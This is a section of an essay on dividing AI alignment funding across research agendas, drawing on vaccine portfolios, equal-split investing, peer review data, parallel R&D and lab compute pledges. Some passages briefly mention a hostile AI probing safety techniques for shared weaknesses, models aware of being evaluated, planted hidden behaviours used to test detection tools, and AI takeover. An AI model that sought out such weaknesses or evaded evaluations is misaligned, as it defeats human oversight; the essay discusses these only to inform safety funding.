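Governments faced a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They had to pay for vaccine factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and vaccines built on the same technology, or platform, could all fail for the same reason. Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme, backed six leading candidates, two on each of three platforms: messenger RNA, viral vectors and protein subunits.

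Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, worked out how many candidates each country should have supported. They give the details of their model in the *Online Appendix Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021). A candidate succeeds only if it clears four hurdles, here with the probabilities they used in August 2020:

1. Nothing about the virus makes every vaccine fail (0.9).
2. The platform works (0.8 for established platforms, 0.6 for RNA and 0.4 for DNA).
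3. The candidate's subcategory within the platform works (0.8).
4. The candidate itself works, and its maker can produce it at scale (0.5 for a candidate in the last phase of clinical trials, down to 0.14 for one not yet in trials).

A late-stage candidate on an established platform therefore has a 28.8% chance of success (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5). Two candidates on the same platform share the first two hurdles, and two in the same subcategory share the first three. The next table shows what a government would gain by adding a second late-stage candidate.

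| Second candidate | Its own chance | Correlation with the first | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subcategory | 28.8% | 0.30 | 43.2% |
| Same platform, different subcategory | 28.8% | 0.16 | 46.1% |
| Different established platform | 28.8% | 0.04 | 48.4% |
| RNA platform | 21.6% | 0.04 | 43.5% |

RNA was a risky choice, since regulators had never approved an RNA vaccine. Even so, pairing the first candidate with an RNA candidate was slightly better than pairing it with a stronger one from its own subcategory. Because of the first hurdle, a government's chance of getting a vaccine that worked could not exceed 90%, however many it supported.

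Ahuja and colleagues calculated that the United States should invest in 27 vaccine candidates to maximise expected benefit minus cost. This calculation is risk-neutral, so the spread comes from diminishing returns. A country can use only so much of any successful vaccine, and the first few candidates add most to the chance of having one. For the world as a whole, half the ideal budget would have produced about 80% of the benefit.

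When Ahuja and colleagues made candidates in the same subcategory more correlated, the American portfolio grew to 30 candidates. They attribute the increase to diversification, but their change also made early-stage candidates more likely to succeed. In their model, the share of American capacity expected to work rose from 21% to 27%, so correlation may not be the main reason the portfolio grew.

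Several vaccines succeeded, including the RNA ones. Ahuja and colleagues write that they may have been lucky, or may have underestimated either the chance of success or the correlation. Diversification turned out not to be critical, though nobody could have known this in advance. The result is weak evidence about the model, because every candidate shared the first hurdle and one pandemic tests that hurdle only once.

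Alignment differs from vaccine development in several ways. Vaccine developers had decades of data on how often candidates fail at each stage, whereas any probability for an alignment "platform" would be close to a guess. A failed vaccine portfolio meant waiting some months for other vaccines, while a failure of alignment might be permanent. A capable and hostile AI system might also study safety techniques to look for a shared weakness, which the virus could not do with vaccines.

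Perhaps the most important difference is that clinical trials showed which vaccines worked before governments gave them to the public, so one success was enough. Nobody can run a comparable trial on AI systems that do not exist yet, and a technique that works on current models may fail on later ones. Suppose again that two independent agendas each have a 30% chance of working, but developers can use only one and cannot tell which works. Their chance of choosing a working one is 30%, the same as with a single agenda. A test that identified the working agenda three times out of four when exactly one worked would raise the chance to 40.5%, halfway to the 51% that perfect knowledge would give.

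## Can a funder know, or learn, what an agenda is worth?

Good estimates of what agendas are worth would be valuable. In the hedging case, a funder who knew which world was real would give everything to A in world G and everything to B in world H, removing an average of 8 points, compared with at most 5 without that knowledge. In the correlated case, the same knowledge adds only 1 point, because B removes 2 points in the world where A fails. A funder can look for such knowledge in expert opinion and past results, or can pay for some research and see what happens.

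### What expert rankings measure

Expert rankings often don't measure the marginal value of research. For *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, 272 experts prioritised 24 kinds of AI risk. A funder can learn from such a ranking that a risk is severe, but not whether another $10 million of research would reduce it.

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* lists the most important priorities separately from the most cost-effective ones, and the two lists differ. The most cost-effective priorities are foundational work such as shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response. The most important ones tend to need large institutions, governments or deep technical research, and many are also among the hardest to carry out. A funder who divided money by importance alone could spend most of it on the least cost-effective work.

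Even a ranking by marginal value would overstate the value of the agendas at the top. Suppose the true values of 18 agendas and the errors in a funder's estimates are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 point and 2 points respectively. On average, the agenda with the highest estimate looks about 4.1 points better than the mean but is only 0.8 points better. The funder can correct for this by moving every estimate four-fifths of the way towards the mean. The order stays the same, but the top agenda seems to deserve much less extra money. Asking more experts also reduces the error, though not by much if they all make the same mistakes.

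### Mechanistic interpretability from 2023 to 2026

Expert opinion of an agenda can also change a great deal in a few years. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, the researcher Neel Nanda introduced mechanistic interpretability by comparing it to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which means recovering readable source code from machine instructions. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. Wiblin summarises his more modest aim as picking up 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, and relying on other techniques to fill the gaps. Nanda also said in the interview that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

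The team then changed its strategy. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, with progress measured on proxy tasks. It urges more researchers to do the same. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on a model's awareness that it is being evaluated, in which the simple method of steering the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex ones.

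Anthropic has continued to defend the more ambitious work. Its *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls interpretability one of the company's "highest-risk, highest-reward investments", but acknowledges that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's researchers were still investigating which internal features can steer a model's behaviour. Shlegeris's judgement that the agenda was probably bad for the field is harsher than anything in DeepMind's account of its change of direction.

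These researchers could all read much the same published results, so their disagreement is partly about what interpretability is for. Someone who wanted a complete account of a model has reason to be disappointed, while someone who wanted a few tools to catch particular problems may be more hopeful than in 2023. A funder who estimated a single probability of success in 2023 would have been judging a research programme that one of its leading teams has since replaced.

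### Why optimisers struggle to beat an equal split

Even investors, who have far more data than alignment funders, often make estimates that are too poor to use. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 portfolio models on seven datasets against an equal split, which uses no estimates. The models included the mean–variance rule, with estimates taken from past returns, and extensions designed to reduce the effect of estimation errors.

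They judged each model on returns it had not used for its estimates, by three measures:

- the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation;
- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the sure return an investor would accept instead of the risky one;
- turnover, which is how much trading the portfolio requires.

None of the 14 models was consistently better than the equal split. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated, using figures based on the American stock market, that the mean–variance rule would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

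The rule needs so much data because average returns are hard to estimate precisely. If an asset's monthly returns are independent and have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average over n months has a standard error of 5/√n points. After ten years the standard error is still about 0.46 points a month, which can easily exceed the true difference between two assets. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes 2,500 months.

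The finding has held up reasonably well. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and concluded that equal weighting is still hard to beat. Other economists have proposed rules that they say do better. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li retests 13 of these rules on many datasets, out of concern that a rule can look good because its inventors tried it on only a few.

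Alignment funders have even less reason than investors to trust a finely optimised split, but the study is weaker evidence that they should divide money equally. Investors bid up the price of any share that looks unusually good, which brings expected returns closer together and makes an equal split hard to beat. No similar process evens out the returns to alignment agendas, and some could be a hundred times as valuable as others. If one agenda in ten produced nearly all the benefit, and returns were proportional to funding, an equal split would achieve only about a tenth of what funding that agenda alone would. A funder could notice a difference that large without 250 years of data, provided there is some evidence of it.

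### How well reviewers predict results

Grantmakers may judge individual proposals more reliably than whole agendas. The best evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, whose reviewers give applications percentile scores, where lower is better.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined 102,740 funded grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, where zero is the best score. The scores explained only about 1% of the variation in grant productivity. If the NIH had funded only half of these grants and chosen them by score, a grant in the top half by citations would have had a 58% chance of selection, compared with 50% in a lottery. Among grants with a score of zero, 17% produced no cited work.

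An earlier analysis by Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that grants with better scores were consistently more productive. It used the same data but included grants with much worse scores, some beyond the 40th percentile. The two results are compatible if reviewers can tell weak proposals from strong ones but cannot detect small differences among the strong ones. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and citations in a different programme, which had funded 227 of 2,063 applications.

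Studies of funded grants can also underrate how well reviewers predict results. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, point out that funded applications cover a narrow range of scores, and that the few with worse scores are not a random sample. The NIH also negotiates with applicants to fix problems reviewers found, so the funded project may be better than the one they scored. Lindner and Nakamura worked at the NIH centre that runs peer review, but their objections are sound.

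However, correcting for the narrow range would raise the correlation that Fang and colleagues found only from about 0.09 among the top fifth to about 0.19 across all applicants, assuming that scores and results were normally distributed. That is better than chance but still low. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% and then choose among them at random or by the agency's priorities. *Research Funding* makes a fuller case for such a lottery, which resembles the one Krakovna suggested for AI safety.

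Citations are a poor measure of scientific value and a worse measure of how much research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Alignment grantmakers cannot run even this imperfect test on themselves, because nobody agrees which past grants reduced risk. Berger recalls that some of Coefficient Giving's most important grantees did not look promising at first. One was a student side project that received $250,000 in 2019 and became MATS, now a large training programme for AI safety researchers. This is a selected example, since funders rarely write in their annual letters about grantees that looked unpromising and stayed that way. But Coefficient did not have to predict the programme's success in 2019, because it could make a small grant then and give more later.

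### Parallel paths

The economist Richard Nelson, who studied weapons development at RAND, argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) for running competing projects through the early, cheap stages of development and then concentrating on the best. He concluded that this strategy is most useful when the advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

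*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) sets out the example from Nelson's 1961 article on parallel R&D. An air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and testing it shows whether the design is good (probability 0.4) or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month of waiting.

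| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

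Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second reduces the chance of having to finish a poor design. Three are best if delay has a cost.

Scherer added the last row, which Nelson had overlooked. An air force that builds a second prototype only if the first disappoints spends less but waits longer. Parallel work is the better choice once a month's delay costs more than about half a million dollars. Scherer also found that working in sequence becomes more attractive when lessons from finished projects are useful in later ones, and parallel work becomes more attractive when projects can share lessons while they are still under way.

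The American atomic bomb project shows how unreliable an early ranking can be. Officials initially supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. According to Scherer, the perceived ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but officials cancelled the planned centrifuge plant less than a year later. Centrifuges eventually worked well enough that poorer countries usually chose them. An official who had funded only the favourite of December 1941 might have chosen a method that didn't work until after the war.

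### A pilot in the two-agenda example

Suppose the funder in the hedging case puts 20% of the budget into a pilot, split evenly between A and B, and gives the remaining 80% to whichever looks better. The pilot money removes 1.2 points in world G and 0.6 in world H. If the pilot reveals the true world, the remaining money removes 8 points in G or 4.8 in H. The totals are 9.2 and 5.4 points, an average of 7.3, compared with 5 for giving everything to A at the start.

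If the pilot reveals nothing, the funder gives the rest to A and expects to remove 4.9 points in total, only 0.1 fewer than without the pilot. If the pilot has a chance r of revealing which world is the real one, the expected total is 4.9 + 2.4r, which exceeds 5 when r is above 1/24, or about 4%. In the correlated case it is 4.9 + 0.8r, so r has to exceed 12.5%.

| Chance that the pilot reveals the world | Hedging case | Correlated case |
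|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| 100% | 7.3 | 5.7 |

A fully revealing pilot also appeals to funders who reject expected value. In the hedging case, its largest regret is 0.8 points, compared with 3.4 for the best split without a pilot. Under the least favourable belief, q = 0.3, the pilot removes 6.5 points in expectation, while the maxmin split removes 4.3.

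Larger pilots need to be more informative. If the pilot uses a fraction f of the budget, the chance r has to exceed f/(6(1 − f)) in the hedging case. For a pilot that uses half the budget, r has to exceed about 17%.

A pilot that misleads is a bigger problem than one that gives no result. Suppose the pilot always points to one of the worlds but is right only with probability s. A funder who follows it in the hedging case expects 1.7 + 5.6s points, so the pilot is worth running only if it is right at least 59% of the time. In the correlated case, the threshold is 71%.

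The loss from waiting for the result can also exceed the cost of the pilot. In the hedging case, a pilot that is certain to reveal which world is the real one is still worthwhile as long as the later money loses less than 36% of its effectiveness. If the pilot has only a 25% chance of revealing this, an 11% loss cancels the benefit. For a funder who expects transformative AI within a few years, a two-year pilot might easily cause a loss that large.

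### What alignment pilots can reveal

An alignment pilot project has to use today's models, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether the world is G or H. An air force, by contrast, can fly a prototype fighter before it buys a fleet. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that methods that work now "may not hold up tomorrow". OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced about £5.6 million for UK AISI's Alignment Project, likewise says that nobody yet knows which approaches will last longest.

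Funders can still learn many useful things from pilots, such as whether a team can recruit good people, what its methods cost to run, and whether a sophisticated technique beats a simple one. Researchers can also hide a behaviour in a model and check whether a tool finds it, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. But they cannot check in the same way whether the tool would work on a system that understood the test better than the test's designers did.

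For this reason, a failure can be more informative than a success. Suppose agenda A's pilot succeeds with probability 0.9 in world G and 0.7 in world H, since current models are fairly easy to handle in both. A success raises q only from 0.5 to 0.56, and the funder continues with A. A failure lowers q to 0.25, and in the hedging case the funder switches to B. The 20% pilot then has an expected value of 5.3 points, all of which comes from the one pilot in five that fails.

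Some failures are also misleading. Debate between two models might do badly today because the models argue poorly, and improve as they become more capable. Theoretical work may produce nothing measurable within a year whether or not it is valuable, so a lack of results is only weak evidence against it. A funder who compared every agenda after twelve months would tend to favour whichever gives the quickest feedback, which could be the one most closely tied to current models.

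Theory might help where experiments cannot. Resolution, an organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is looking for principled reasons to think that good behaviour in situations people control will carry over to situations they cannot. One example would be a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour rare, given enough training and data. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions, though it does not expect to prove it for real neural networks. It would then try to bring practice as close to those assumptions as possible. This would give a funder better evidence about q, but not certainty.

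### Resolution's staged grant

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution shows how a funder can commit money in stages. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Resolution announced the grant in July, a month after it was established, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

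Staging matters more when the initial investigation is short, because the funder then has to learn most of what it will know about a grantee after funding starts. Coefficient Giving confirmed its largest AI safety grant to date six weeks after the first conversation. It took 12 days to approve an initial $10 million for an institute where the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

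The published conditions protect Coefficient against giving Resolution more money than it can use. They do not depend on whether the research works, so meeting them would reveal little about worlds G and H. Meeting the conditions for a larger investment might reveal more, because Resolution originally planned to raise $100–150 million and then at least ten times as much if it could show that it was exploring many lines of research successfully. The whole $160 million can therefore be seen as a pilot for a possible investment of more than a billion dollars.

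Resolution is also a portfolio in itself, and describes its research as a set of bets "all of which could fail", spread across areas such as scalable oversight, learning theory and game theory. Research directors will run these bets with considerable independence within one organisation. Resolution argues that groups in separate organisations might exchange ideas only every six months, which allows very few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away. Scherer's point about parallel projects that learn from one another applies here, though people who work so closely may also come to share assumptions.

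A smaller pilot would have been cheaper but might not have tested Resolution's plan, which needs 40 to 80 staff and a great deal of computing power. Researchers are also unlikely to leave secure jobs for a six-month trial. But hiring on this scale can set back other agendas. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers who could found new organisations are scarce, and that it may be recruiting them. If it is, the rest of the field could look less promising partly because Resolution has hired from it.

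Conditions based on research results would be harder to write. Resolution says it will use the grant either to make progress or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Convincing evidence of an obstacle could be its most useful finding, because every funder would then know to move money elsewhere. If the grant paid the next instalment only for positive results, researchers would have a reason not to look for obstacles.

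---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. The survey of 53 experts is missing because the researcher's tool blocked the study's own page and returned an instruction not to seek it elsewhere. The researcher left you to decide whether to use the arXiv copy. I found no decision, so I used neither that copy (S1) nor the conference abstract (S30) above. Open Philanthropy's 21 areas are also missing because the tool blocked the call's page. If you approve using the survey, it belongs under "What expert rankings measure".

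## Fixed shares that funders and laboratories use or propose

A funder who cannot estimate what each agenda is worth, or learn it in time, can set percentages in advance and keep to them. Foundations and laboratories use or propose such shares for different purposes. A foundation may reserve a percentage for each cause, such as AI safety or animal welfare. An AI safety funder may divide its money between parts of the field. A laboratory may reserve some of its computing power for safety research of any kind, but if it promised 20%, it would still have to divide that 20% between interpretability, control and theory.

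### Worldview diversification

The best-documented division between causes comes from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defended putting significant resources behind every worldview the funder finds highly plausible, where a worldview is a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. For example, campaigns against cages for hens would do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as a leading malaria charity if a year of a chicken's life is worth as much as a year of a human's, but no good if chickens do not suffer in a morally relevant way.

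Karnofsky's argument depends mostly on diminishing returns, not on a dislike of risk, since he wanted Open Philanthropy to be risk-neutral. He guessed that once a cause such as farm animal welfare or AI risk was receiving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best of ten worldviews and 1 unit under each of the others. By his guess, putting the whole budget into the best worldview would yield 10 units, while an even split would yield 14.

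On these numbers, an even spread beats full concentration if the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. He also doubted that anyone could add up the good done under different moral views.

His second argument avoids adding them up. Ten people with different values who don't yet know which of them will control a large fortune might agree that whoever gets it will put some money into each person's favourite cause. If that person spends a tenth on each, their own cause gets half the good it would have got from the whole fortune, and each of the other nine gets the same amount instead of nothing.

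Karnofsky also gave practical reasons. A foundation with staff in several causes can expand quickly in one of them if it changes its mind, apply lessons from one cause to another, and advise donors who hold different views. He did not propose equal shares or any other specific split.

### The 2018 plan for capital buckets

In 2018 Open Philanthropy published some tentative figures. It planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants and for deciding whether to spend now or save. It expected to recommend:

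- at least 50% of all available capital for a group of "long-termist" buckets, which would judge grants by their effect on civilisation's long-run prospects and would probably favour work on global catastrophic risks;
- about 10% for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator;
- at least $50 million a year for policy work and another $50 million a year for scientific research, for at least five years;
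- a substantial amount for farm animal welfare, with no figure attached.

Open Philanthropy expected these figures to guide its giving for one to five years and warned that they could easily change. Staff would estimate the key quantities and compare their answers, but the donors behind Good Ventures would make the final decision. The two minimums are set in dollars, so unlike the percentages, they represent a smaller share of a larger budget. A minimum of $50 million is 25% of a $200 million budget but 5% of a $1 billion one.

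Open Philanthropy considered using a single measure of good for all its grants, but feared that this would put nearly all the money behind one worldview. The choice of unit could determine which one. For example, a funder might give equal credence to the view that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human and the view that it counts for nothing. If the funder measures good in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, and most of the money goes to chickens because helping them is so cheap. If it measures good in chicken lives, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so the average is astronomical and the money goes to humans.

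Some people also take the human-centred view because they distrust explicit calculations based on so little knowledge. Open Philanthropy thought that using another such calculation to settle their objection would assume the point in dispute.

The plan allowed for exceptions under an "outlier opportunities" principle, by which the funder should accept a modest, ordinary loss according to one plausible worldview in return for a huge and unusual gain according to another. In Open Philanthropy's example, cage-free reforms do as much good per dollar as improving five years of human life, while ordinary global health grants improve one year for every $500. The funder then finds a way to improve 2 million years for $1 million, or two years per dollar. This is about 1,000 times as good as the usual health grant but still less than half as good as the cage-free work. Under the principle, the funder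 should pay for it, even though a funder using the single measure would turn it down. Open Philanthropy suggested that the first money spent under any worldview might often qualify, because it pays for staff who can find the best opportunities.

It also considered treating worldviews as agents who could make deals. Suppose two worldviews have $50 million a year each. Every dollar does twice as much good as usual by the first worldview's standards in the first year, and by the second worldview's standards in the second year. If each gets an extra $20 million from the other in its good year, each achieves 170 units of good by its own standards over the two years, compared with 150 without the deal.

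With deals and exceptions like these, the 2018 percentages were closer to a starting point for negotiation than to a strict fixed-share rule.

Coefficient still funds global health and farm animal welfare alongside AI safety, which is consistent with worldview diversification. Its published totals record only what it gave, so they don't show whether it set percentages beforehand, but they suggest that the shares have changed. AI safety received roughly 35% to 40% of Coefficient's money in 2025. If AI safety gets the expected $1 billion in 2026 and Coefficient's other funding stays the same, its share will rise to about 60%.

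### Budgets within one funder

The Survival and Flourishing Fund fixes budgets more explicitly. Before its recommenders had judged the applications, it announced a range for how much it expected to give through each of six channels for 2026. The last column of the table is calculated as if every channel ends up at the same point in its range.

| Channel | Recommenders | Budget | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
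| Main track | 6 | $10–20 million | 50% |
| Freedom track | 3 | $2–4 million | 10% |
| Fairness track | 3 | $2–4 million | 10% |
| Climate change round | its own panel | $2–4 million | 10% |
| Animal welfare round | its own panel | $2–4 million | 10% |
| Human self-enhancement round | its own panel | $2–4 million | 10% |

The Main track's share could vary widely within these ranges. It would be 33% if Main got $10 million and every other channel got $4 million, but 67% if Main got $20 million and the others got $2 million each. Among the first three tracks alone, the implied shares are 71% for Main and 14% each for Freedom and Fairness.

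The fund uses the Freedom track to look for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness track to look for ways to use AI to empower people who have little power. It gave Main a larger budget because Main covers both values and many others. The fund created the separate theme rounds to support kinds of organisation that its earlier rounds may have passed over. The theme rounds divide money between causes, though the fund connects each cause to AI. It suggests, for example, that the way people treat animals now may influence how AI systems treat sentient beings later, and that enhancing human intelligence could help people keep pace with AI.

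These budgets determine who controls the money more than what it funds. Recommenders on all three main tracks can consider every eligible application to the main round, whichever track the applicant had in mind. In 2025, for example, most of the money recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came from the Freedom panel. A theme round is more restrictive because its recommenders see only applications to that theme.

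None of the six budgets is for a technical agenda. There seems to be no public evidence that any major funder of AI safety sets fixed percentages for interpretability, control, theory or similar lines of research, though some may do so privately.

### Pledges and estimates by laboratories

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It said nobody knew how to control a system much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on large amounts of computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) counts this promise among the commitments that came before the current proposals to slow AI development.

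The pledge covered a fixed stock of computing power and excluded anything OpenAI added later. If a laboratory's total doubles every year, 20% of the original stock is 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 1.25% after four. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while the share of its computing power devoted to safety fell almost to zero.

OpenAI appears not to have kept this pledge. It disbanded the team responsible, Superalignment, in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that its allocation never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

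In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for public funders and large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that safety research was lagging, since only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The proposed share covers money, not only computing power, and it includes ethical use, which is a broader category than alignment.

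Anthropic has published a measurement instead of a target. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out mainly by AI used about 12%. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it wants the public and governments to see more of what happens inside labs, and expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together. It chose to track computing power partly because outsiders can check it more easily than most other research inputs. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying that this could make computing power "a critical lever in a future pacing effort".

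The 6% figure covers a single week, and Anthropic decided which work counted as safety. The figure also excludes the computing power used to serve customers. If R&D used two-thirds of all the company's computing power, safety's share of the total would be about 4%. But Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Safety's share of staff or salaries could therefore be considerably higher than 6%.

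### Proposed legal minimums

The most detailed proposal for mandatory shares is *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group. It suggests that the US government require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it makes public, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The customer minimum would let companies keep earning money while they slow down. The safety minimum would give them a useful purpose for the computing power they free up, and they could also meet it by donating computing power to outside nonprofits.

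The safety research has to be public because a regulator would struggle to tell it apart from capability research, and much work is both. A company that used its public allocation to improve its models would fund the work alone and share the benefit with every competitor. But if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best models and code out of safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant. The group would therefore let auditors approve some redactions. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little damage if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it towards 25% once the arrangement seemed to work. The group thinks well-run limits on risk would be better than constant percentages.

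*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal on the same group's blog, would instead cap capability research, for instance at 15% of computing power. Companies would log what their chips do, classify the work and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

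A cap does not guarantee any safety research. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for R&D that does not advance capabilities rises only from 4% to 11%.

### What each percentage measures

The headline figures are hard to compare because they are shares of different things.

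| Source | Share | Share of what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Computing power secured by then, over four years | Pledge |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third | AI R&D budgets | Recommendation |
| Anthropic, 2026 | About 6% | R&D computing power in one week | Estimate |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | At least 5%, later 25% | All computing power | Proposed law |
| Larsen and Dean, 2026 | At most 15% for capabilities | All computing power | Proposed cap |

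The AI Futures Project's 25% is far more demanding than Bengio and colleagues' third because it is a share of all computing power, including what serves customers. If customers get 70%, R&D gets the other 30%, and safety would take 25 of those 30 points, or 83%. On the same split, even the 5% starting level would give safety 17% of R&D computing power, nearly three times Anthropic's estimate for itself.

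The figures also depend on what counts as safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in much the same way and that companies could not evade by relabelling their work. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet both conditions, but it would leave no room for safety research. They propose a narrower definition that still tends to count doubtful cases as capabilities, because a company could defeat the purpose of a limit on capability research by labelling that research as safety. Under a definition like that, Anthropic's 6% might well be lower, even if its staff did the same research.

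## Can fixed shares be defended?

A funder who sets percentages in advance will usually get some of them wrong. Fixed shares can still make sense if the errors do little harm, or if keeping to a percentage has benefits that the decision rules leave out. The simplest fixed share to test is an equal split between agendas A and B.

### The cost of an equal split

Each rule has its own measure of success. In the table, each arrow points from the best result by that measure to the result of a 50/50 split.

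| Rule and its measure | Share to A, hedging case | Best → 50/50 | Share to A, correlated case | Best → 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at q = 0.5 | 100% | 5 → 4.5 | 100% | 5 → 4.5 |
| Mean–variance, λ = 0.1 (expected points minus the penalty) | 49% | 4.39 → 4.39 | 44% | 3.89 → 3.89 |
| Minimax regret, q from 0.3 to 0.8 (largest regret, so lower is better) | 74% | 1.34 → 2.6 | 93% | 0.19 → 1.4 |
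| Maxmin, q from 0.3 to 0.8 (lowest expected value) | 29% | 4.29 → 3.9 | 0% | 3.2 → 3.1 |
| Expected logarithm at q = 0.5 (the sure payoff with the same logarithm) | 37.5% | 4.33 → 4.24 | 0% | 3.46 → 2.83 |

No rule gives exactly half, though mean–variance comes close for some values of λ. At λ = 1, splitting the budget in half loses 0.9 points in the hedging case and 3.6 in the correlated case. The logarithmic funder loses 2% in the hedging case but 18% in the correlated case, where half the budget goes to an agenda that achieves nothing in world H.

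Equal shares are hardest to defend under minimax regret. If q is 0.8, A is much better than B, and an equal split gives half the money to B. Giving everything to A would limit the regret to 1.8 points in the hedging case and 0.2 in the correlated case, so a funder using this rule would rather back A alone than split equally.

A funder unsure which rule to follow might still like the equal split, because it avoids some much worse results. In the hedging case, giving everything to A cuts the maxmin value from 4.29 points to 3, and giving everything to B raises the largest regret to 5.2.

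### When wrong shares are cheap

All these figures assume that returns are proportional to spending. If returns instead grow with the square root of spending, and the whole budget would remove *a* points if spent on one agenda or *b* points if spent on the other, the best split removes √(*a*² + *b*²) points and an equal split removes (*a* + *b*)/√2.

| Productivity of the two agendas | Loss from an equal split, proportional returns | Loss, square-root returns |
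|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 2 and 1 | 25% | 5% |
| 10 and 1 | 45% | 23% |

The last column compares an equal split with the choice of a funder who knows which agenda is better, which few funders do. Suppose one agenda is ten times as productive as the other, but the funder has only a 60% chance of identifying it. The funder's best split then gives 66% to the agenda it favours, and an equal split does only 1.3% worse on average. If the funder has a 75% chance of being right, the equal split does 7% worse, and at 90% it does 16% worse. Equal shares therefore do much worse only when the agendas differ greatly and the funder can tell which is better.

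*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimates how much research productivity varies, using a survey that asked American professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The answers imply how productive the professors expect to be. By this measure, a researcher at the 90th percentile of a major field was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. In narrower fields the ratio was about 29.

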